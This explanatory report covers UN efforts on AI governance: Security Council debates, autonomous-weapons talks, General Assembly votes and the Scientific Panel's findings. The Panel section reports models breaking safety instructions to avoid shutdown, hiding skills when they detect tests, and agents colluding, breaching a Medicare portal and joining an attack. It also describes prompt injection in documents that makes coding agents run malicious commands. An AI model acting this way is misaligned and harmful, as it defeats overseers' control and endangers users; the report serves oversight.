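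The governments stayed roughly where they had been. Kratsios told members, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and said that they should help each other build expertise at home. His point is fair, but it also supports the shared testing and incident reports that Amodei had asked for. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Still, the American tone had changed a little. In 2025 Kratsios mocked talk of existential risk, but a year later he said that the United States had taken steps to develop "superintelligence" safely, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish report. Washington was also discussing a system with Beijing for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, so its objection was less to international contact over AI than to rules made by a body it doesn't control.

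China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Chinese envoys have argued for this since 2023 and have presented China as the great power that wants the UN involved. But in the remarks reporters quoted, Fu did not ask the Council itself to act. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, states that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control, and said that any international dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus. The meeting ended without an agreement.

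### Meetings and statements outside the debates

Members can also meet informally. In an Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992, one or more members invite the others to hear outside speakers, and the Council keeps no official record. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised another on using AI for peace in April 2025. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes an idea from the April meeting that the whole Council could regularly review new technologies, as some of its committees already have. On 2 September 2026, members held another informal session on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts.

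The Council has come closest to a collective position on AI in a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, which Switzerland drafted. In it, all 15 members pledged to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effects on peace and security. The statement covered science and technology in general and did not create a procedure for doing so.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four governments recalled the Council's main responsibility for international peace, said that uses of AI must comply with international law, and promised to keep following the matter. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think-tank, the statement deliberately took no position on how to govern AI, so that interested members could keep following the subject without a dispute over jurisdiction.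 This seems a generous reading, because the statement asked for little and still only four of the 15 members joined it, not including South Korea, which had chaired the Council's AI debate three months earlier.

### Why there is no resolution

The United States would probably veto a resolution that created global rules for AI developers. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated his government's "total" rejection of global AI governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States might allow a weaker text that only described AI as a possible threat to peace, but Russia might block it. Security Council Report says that Russia is concerned about pre-empting the results of other UN groups, such as the one on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Russia can also block decisions in that group.

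Something similar happened with climate change in December 2021, when Ireland and Niger proposed that the Council take account of climate risks in its conflict prevention work. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the draft. India also voted against it, arguing that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate talks, where every country takes part. The draft would not have obliged any state to cut its emissions, but governments objected to the precedent. An equally mild resolution on AI could meet the same opposition.

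The law is a smaller obstacle. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It decides for itself what counts as a threat, and in 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa one. An AI agent that shut down a country's power grid could qualify at least as easily as an epidemic. But the Council has never explained when AI would amount to such a threat. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this as one of five gaps in the Council's readiness.

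### The precedent of resolution 1540

People who want the Council to act on AI have a strong precedent in resolution 1540. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after it emerged that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export of related materials. States did not have to sign or ratify the resolution, whereas a treaty with the same content would have taken years, and the countries where smugglers were most active could have refused to join.

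A similar resolution on AI could require every government to make developers test their most capable models, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be the best subject for such a resolution. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to outlaw help for private groups that try to build these weapons, whatever tools they use, but it was written long before language models and does not specify what an AI company must do to keep its products from providing that help. The Council could specify this without deciding anything about AI in general.

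The analogy fails because an AI resolution would burden the permanent members' own companies. Resolution 1540 concerned private groups and left the permanent members' arsenals alone, so they gave up very little. The private groups covered by an AI resolution would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the burden would fall on American companies, followed by Chinese ones. The United States, the chief promoter of Resolution 1540 in 2004, would be the state most likely to veto an AI resolution.

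Several governments also complained in 2004 that the 15 countries behind Resolution 1540 had no right to legislate for the rest of the world. Pakistan, which was then on the Council, shared this complaint but voted in favour. African states, which have no permanent seat, could make the same complaint about AI with more force, because Attaf and Kabba have already objected to a few countries' power over the technology. Enforcement has also been weak, because the committee that oversees the resolution collects reports and arranges help for states that ask for it but doesn't punish those that do little. A similar resolution on AI would probably leave the same gaps in countries that have no one qualified to test a model.

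### Whether the Council is the right forum

Those who think the Council is the wrong forum can also point to how it works. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that could be attributed to them, whereas attacks that use AI often involve private companies and software that outsiders can't inspect. The Council has no standing source of technical advice on AI. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and regular discussions of military AI, but the Council has no systematic way of drawing on either. Some Council members see this separation as a sensible division of labour.

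The Council can meet within hours, while the Assembly's processes run on an annual calendar. If one state believed that another's AI had attacked its early-warning satellites, the two could use the Council to exchange explanations in front of governments that want to prevent a war. The veto would not stop them from meeting. This makes the Council more promising for handling an AI emergency than for writing rules for AI companies, although it would handle an emergency better if its members had already agreed on what evidence to ask for.

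The Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members are too divided to create a new AI body within the Council, and recommends using existing tools instead. Members could ask for regular briefings on AI, include it in their discussions of particular countries, and have the experts who monitor sanctions look out for it. For example, in a routine 2021 report on the arms embargo on Libya, the Council's experts described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that had attacked retreating forces the year before and could, they said, strike without a connection to an operator. The experts did not establish that any drone had done so, but this became the most widely discussed possible case of autonomous weapons in combat.

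### What it means that company heads brief the Council

Under its rules of procedure, the Council may invite anyone it considers competent to supply it with information. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the first debate, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he briefed the second. In 2026, three of the four briefers were chief executives of AI companies (Altman in person, Amodei and Delangue by video).

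Amodei and Altman know things that Council members can't find out elsewhere, including what their companies' unreleased models can do. They also asked for more international oversight than their own government will accept, which makes them more believable than if they had asked to be left alone. But they risked little by asking, because they knew that Washington would refuse. Common testing standards could also help large companies, which can afford the tests, compete against smaller rivals and developers who give their models away. Amodei's one promise that did not depend on any government was that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but the Council cannot check whether it does.

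The speakers included no Chinese developer, though any rules would have to cover Chinese models too. They also included no one from the countries that had complained a year earlier about being left behind. AI companies are themselves involved in war. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, and the Geneva Graduate Institute points to Palantir's targeting software in Ukraine and to a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply Israel.

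Barrot writes that he summoned the executives, but the Council had no power to make them attend or to demand documents. A national parliament can put much more pressure on executives, although Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry two weeks later.

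## What has the UN agreed on autonomous weapons and military AI?

By early December 2026, UN members had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on a two-year effort to write an instrument about them, but not on any new binding rule. On other military uses of AI, they had passed non-binding resolutions and arranged talks.

Most of the detailed work takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in battle, and campaigners would like to repeat that success with autonomous weapons.

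### The expert group

Diplomats met informally on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to every party to the convention, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the convention's review conference in 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which attracted little support. The conference gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 and a vague instruction to consider proposals.

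In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, to draft elements of an instrument. An element is a paragraph that could go into a treaty, a code of conduct or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about the final product could still work on the wording. The parties hoped the experts would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch government's diplomatic briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the experts needed until the last night of the mandate. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the experts officially adopted their report on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ended early on the 5th.

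The draft followed a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. States disagree about which weapons belong in each tier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2026)) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, along with those whose effects nobody can predict. It would let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a bridge or taxi that becomes a target only because of how the enemy uses it. These rules would allow a naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles but ban a drone that hunts people by their body heat.

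### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that in den Bosch revised as the talks went on, keeps the word "lethal" from the talks' official title but also covers weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Taken literally, the word would let a government exempt a weapon by saying that it only destroys radars.

Negotiators took longer to settle which verbs the draft should use to describe these weapons. In September 2025 it covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, and whether to add "identify" was one of that week's most debated questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks. By December the draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage", which is a narrower description because a weapon has to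 do all three by itself. Suppose analysts mark 40 vehicles on a map as rocket launchers, and a drone chooses which to attack. The drone selects and engages its targets, but its owner could argue that the description doesn't cover it because people identified them.

On the last day, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the compromise, which is recorded in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon fits the description if it is capable of these tasks, whatever its designers intended. A weapon told to attack any tank it finds is therefore included, because it selects which tanks to attack. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, the weapon is apparently excluded, and the drone with the 40 marked vehicles might be too. Colombia and Ireland have since said they want future work to draw on the chair's statement, but Türkiye regards the description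 as having no bearing on future agreements.

Even the broadest version leaves out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, so the CCW's agenda does not cover the best-documented military use of AI. Armies have used such software to help choose thousands of targets in recent wars.

### How much human control

Robert in den Bosch asked governments in 2025 whether a person must always control or supervise a weapon while it selects and attacks a target. The alternative was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a person could exercise earlier, for example by choosing the area and type of target before launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But a government could use the phrase to claim that an officer who programmed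 a drone three days before was still controlling it when it attacked.

The experts settled on the words "control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly. They agreed that complying with the law requires both, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Türkiye immediately stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A government that wants to keep its present practice can therefore accept the wording.

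The report lost several safeguards in the final week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records what delegates said about the report a few days later. Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of requirements that weapons behave reliably and predictably and that investigators can trace what the weapons did. Ireland also regretted the loss of new legal reviews for modified systems. Norway wanted a person to authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

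The experts kept a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with predictability. But delegates disagreed about what they had adopted. The French delegate saw clear prohibitions in the report, while Brazil thought they had been weakened and Cuba complained that the two-tier approach was missing.

### Majorities in New York

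Supporters of a treaty have used the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to show how few governments oppose them.

| Vote | Subject | For and against | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3 | Set up informal consultations in New York |
| December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
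| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6 | Urged the Geneva experts to finish their elements |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5 | Set up informal exchanges in Geneva |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9 | Demanded human control and oversight |
| October 2026 (First Committee only) | Autonomous weapons | 163–5 | Called for negotiations |

Russia opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which it saw as an attempt to undermine the Geneva experts. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger also voted against it in the First Committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States did not oppose that text or abstain, but it resisted any step towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes it as the most notable of the few states that kept a negotiating mandate out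 of the 2024 resolution. By 2025 the United States was voting against the resolution as a whole.

The UN General Assembly's language has become stronger. In 2025 its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* urged the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. India, which had voted no in 2023, was no longer among them.

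Fewer states support a binding treaty than the 163 that voted in favour, since a government can favour negotiations and still want them to produce something weaker. At least 35 of those 163 don't belong to the CCW, so they don't count towards its consensus.

### The review conference of November 2026

When the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva on 16 November, a treaty had more support than five years earlier. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, up from 42 in September 2025. They included 66 parties to the convention, slightly more than half of its membership. By the middle of the conference, the group counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. In 2021, Human Rights Watch had listed 40 states calling for new law.

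Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, the American delegate had asked for several more years of detailed work, with more meetings each year, smaller groups of specialists and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Israel stressed that the experts' report did not commit anyone to a particular kind of instrument.

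Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. Some delegations would not accept "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though other reports give the word as "elaborate". The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

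The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible, although Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. In September, the ICRC's delegate had tried to prevent this outcome by repeatedly describing the experts' old mandate as finished.

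The change from drafting elements to developing an instrument is a gain. Russia had to accept that the group would produce more than a discussion. But Russia and the United States can both still block the result, and either can insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary. The ICRC's reading is therefore more convincing, especially because two years is a long time in AI development. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told reporters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

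Supporters could try to get around the opposition without leaving the convention. Under its Article 8, a majority of the parties can require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September that states explore this. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate would be just enough for a majority if they all agreed to this route. But the conference would probably still try to adopt its text by consensus, so the deadlock might continue there.

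Some observers and former military officials favour a process outside the UN framework, like the one that banned landmines. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions among states. Singapore's delegate said a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective.

### Whether existing law is enough

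International humanitarian law, the law on how armed forces may fight, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Governments meeting in Geneva disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

Opponents of a rule specifically on autonomous weapons can point out that the law already forbids an army to use a weapon it cannot direct at a military target, whether a person or a computer guides the weapon. A rule aimed at autonomy might ban a weapon that spares civilians and leave a cruder one legal. For example, an artillery shell with a good sensor might break off its attack on an ambulance, which an unguided shell can't distinguish from a tank. Russia made this argument in September, saying that autonomous weapons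 could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control.

Compliance with a treaty would also be difficult to check. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and inspectors could not tell the difference from outside. Governments that complied might give up useful weapons while others secretly kept them. This is probably the best practical argument against a treaty.

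The case for a treaty is that existing law requires judgments that an officer may be unable to make. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol an empty valley for six hours and attack any rocket launcher it finds. In the fourth hour, refugees camp beside one of the launchers. The law requires someone to weigh their lives against the value of destroying that launcher, but the officer doesn't know which launcher the drone will attack, or when. The law also requires feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether six hours was too long. A treaty could limit how long a weapon may search, over how large an area and for what kinds of target. Engineers could design weapons to meet those limits, and a court could more easily tell when someone had ignored them.

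States also disagree about what existing law requires. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that every "must" in the experts' report applied to each state only as far as its own obligations required. Like the United States, Israel and India, it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on targeting and obliges states to review new weapons. Much of the protocol still binds these states as customary law, but Türkiye refused to accept the report's wording as evidence of customary law. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could weaken the law.

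Supporters of a treaty therefore have the better legal argument. But armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, whereas autonomous weapons are so useful that the leading military powers may never agree to restrict them. A clear treaty could still influence those powers if they rejected it, for example by making arms manufacturers and allies reluctant to be involved with such weapons, but this would take years and might not work.

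Both sides' legal arguments leave out the danger that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. Humanitarian law protects people once fighting has begun, but a flash war could start even if every automated shot hit a lawful military target. The Assembly did list miscalculation, escalation and an arms race among its concerns in its 2024 resolution. That year, Human Rights Watch argued that the Geneva talks had neglected such effects on international security and that the Assembly was a better place to discuss them.

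### Military AI beyond weapons

The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on "AI in the military domain", which covers intelligence analysis, planning and advice to commanders as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first in 2024. It led to a 2025 report in which Guterres collected governments' views on the opportunities and risks. In December 2025 the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss the report, the norms governments had proposed and what to do next.

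These exchanges, planned for 2026, were the first UN talks to cover the targeting software that the CCW leaves out. They were also among the weakest kinds of UN process, because informal exchanges cannot adopt rules.

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against the 2025 resolution. It required no state to change its weapons or software, so the United States now opposed even discussing the subject at the UN.

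### Pledges on nuclear weapons

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons should be easier to obtain, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement.

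The 2022 pledge covers actions that *inform* a decision, which could include analysing radar data for signs of an attack, whereas Biden and Xi referred only to the decision itself. A president could therefore keep their promise by making the decision personally, even if an AI system's false alarm had prompted it. Neither pledge included a way to check compliance.

In December 2025 the Assembly went further and called for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until states eliminate the weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons, six voted against the resolution (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and three did not (China, India and Pakistan).

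The Assembly's demand goes further than the promise Britain, France and the United States had already made. It covers whole systems, including the communications links, and it treats nuclear weapons as something that states should eventually give up, which these three governments usually resist in UN texts. Their vote against it is therefore weak evidence that they plan to automate nuclear decisions, though it does show that they prefer a pledge whose limits they have written themselves.

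### Voluntary pledges outside the UN

The United States took the same approach to military AI as a whole in February 2023, when it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of AI systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, and test the systems throughout their working lives. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included the promise about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it from the text it opened for endorsement that November.

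By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Israel and most of America's allies, but not China, Russia or India. Its advice on testing and training is sensible, and an army can follow it without waiting for its rivals. But the declaration provides for no inspections and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It also lets each government decide how much human control is appropriate, the question that has divided the experts in Geneva.

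The REAIM summits on military AI involved a wider group of governments. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" on responsible use. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States, supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for human responsibility, risk assessments and suitable human control. China declined to support it.

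The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a text with more practical commitments, such as clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed it, and the United States and China did not. Tension between Washington and its European allies made some delegations wary of signing anything. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear falling behind rivals who don't accept them. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Some of these countries are buying AI for war, and Ukraine is already fighting with it.

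## What has the UN built for civilian AI?

For civilian AI, UN members have set up a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. Neither can make rules or demand information from a company. Governments took almost two years to agree on the panel and the meeting, and fifteen months later they split in a vote on a text meant to support them.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

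In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 people from governments, companies and universities to advise him on AI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office within the UN. They also considered an international agency with powers to monitor AI and enforce rules. They did not recommend one yet, but said states might need it if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

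In 2024 the United States and China each took a resolution on AI through the General Assembly without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and respect for human rights in its design and use, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Morning Star reported that China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China's own resolution followed in July with the support of 140 countries. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that it called for help to give developing countries better access to AI. Neither resolution was binding, so each power gave up little by accepting the other's, but that much agreement would be hard to repeat today.

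In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology attached to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed an amendment on non-interference in states' internal affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. The Compact committed governments to two of the advisers' ideas, the scientific panel and the dialogue. The global fund was still a proposal in July 2026.

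Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over how the two bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Supporters wanted different things from it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union cared most about the Panel's scientific independence. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted help to build their own AI industries and a say in how the world governs the technology.

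The coalition had good reason to want a UN forum. According to a UN count cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

### How the Panel works

Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and his own digital technology office reviewed them, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities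 Resolution count*. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions, including international peace and security. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence.

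Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to publish their rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. Those rules matter because experts serving in a personal capacity may still have employers with money at stake.

The Panel summarises existing research and does no experiments. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, it can report that outsiders are unable to check developers' safety tests, but it can't tell governments to pass a law that gives inspectors access. Even so, its members have already made what amount to mild recommendations. They write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the UN would be a promising host for regular talks between developers, scientists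 and governments.

### What the Panel found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work, including more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the staff who helped produce it. The report represents a "broad consensus", so individual members need not agree with every point.

The Panel finds that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and can't guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such tests may also become less informative, because the best models are getting better at recognising them. A model that detects a test could hide a dangerous skill, whether or not someone told it to.

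Testing agents one at a time also doesn't show what they might do together. The Panel warns that agents could misunderstand each other, come into conflict or collude, and that scientists still understand these risks poorly. Within two weeks of that warning, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many governments and companies hope to manage such risks by having a person check the agent's work. The Panel finds that adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, doesn't automatically improve the result. People are most useful where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context, involves an ethical judgment or produces something a computer can't verify. But nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure, such as how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent or which of its actions must be reversible.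 Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have spent years on a very similar question.

The Panel's main example of AI's effect on security is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found software flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer by sending it two malformed packets of data. Another was in a widely used video program, where automated tools had run the faulty code five million times without catching the flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before.

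AI agents can also be targets. Attackers who hid instructions in documents that coding agents read got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The Panel expects the balance between attackers and defenders to depend partly on how quickly the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services adopt AI for their own defence, but it doesn't predict which side will gain the advantage.

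The Panel is less sure about biological weapons. It finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous organisms, but it can't yet draw a confident conclusion about the size of this risk. It also has little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes of ethics, but few come with any measure of their practical effect.

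### The evidence dilemma

Governments that wait for good evidence about AI may get it too late to prevent harm, while those that act early may choose the wrong rule. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. Its use in both reports is therefore weak evidence that two groups of scientists reached the same view independently.

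The OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal twelve days before the Panel published its warning that agents were already violating instructions. The Panel couldn't mention the breach because OpenAI hadn't noticed it yet. Even when a company notices an incident, it may not disclose it. The Panel reports that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that assurances of safety therefore depend largely on the developers' goodwill.

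The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes three ways to get better evidence sooner: harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including reports of serious incidents. Monitoring would have helped most in the Australian case, if OpenAI had been looking for such incidents.

A yearly report is also slow for this subject. The Panel cites a finding that the length of some software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, that length will grow to between 2.7 and 5.7 times its current level in the ten months before the Panel's next annual report is due. To keep up, the Panel can publish shorter briefs on urgent topics. Its examples include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not AI agents or cyber attacks, though the list is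 open.

Unlike the UN's climate panel, the AI panel doesn't label its main findings with levels of confidence, such as "medium" or "high". It lists seven areas where the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions, but a minister reading the rest can't easily tell which claims rest on many studies and which on one or two. The account of Mythos, for example, relies heavily on Anthropic's publications, although Mozilla supplied the Firefox figures. Loss of control is not among the seven areas, although much of the evidence for it at the time came from laboratories. Incidents disclosed since July have made the panel's concern look better founded, but a confidence scale would have made the warning more useful when it appeared.

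The co-chairs' public statements went further than the report. In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", and Ressa said that the risks "to our species" are too high. The Panel's forty experts probably could not have agreed on Ressa's wording, and leaving it out of the report made the Panel more credible.

### From Geneva to New York

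El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 30 of the Panel's members were due to attend so that governments could question them in person. But delegations had only five days to read the report beforehand. The UN provided the executive summary in six languages and the full text in English and French, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

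Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs summarise the discussion and governments don't negotiate a closing text. States therefore can't block the result, but they don't have to accept it. This arrangement suits a first meeting between countries with very different concerns. If it continues for long, governments may see little reason to send anyone with the authority to make commitments.

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when governments will have the Panel's first full annual report. It is still unclear which governments will be able to take part. In November 2026 Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully. This is a serious weakness because the forum's main advantage over other AI meetings is that every country can attend.

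### The vote of November 2026

Russia drafted a resolution in late 2026 that was supposed to support the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

| Date | Decision on civilian AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote |
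| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on help for developing countries | No vote |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote on the text |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel | 117–2 |
| November 2026 (Second Committee only) | Russian draft on the Panel and Dialogue | 79–57 |

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran were among those in favour. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states, and calls for wider access for developing countries. It also includes a paragraph on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

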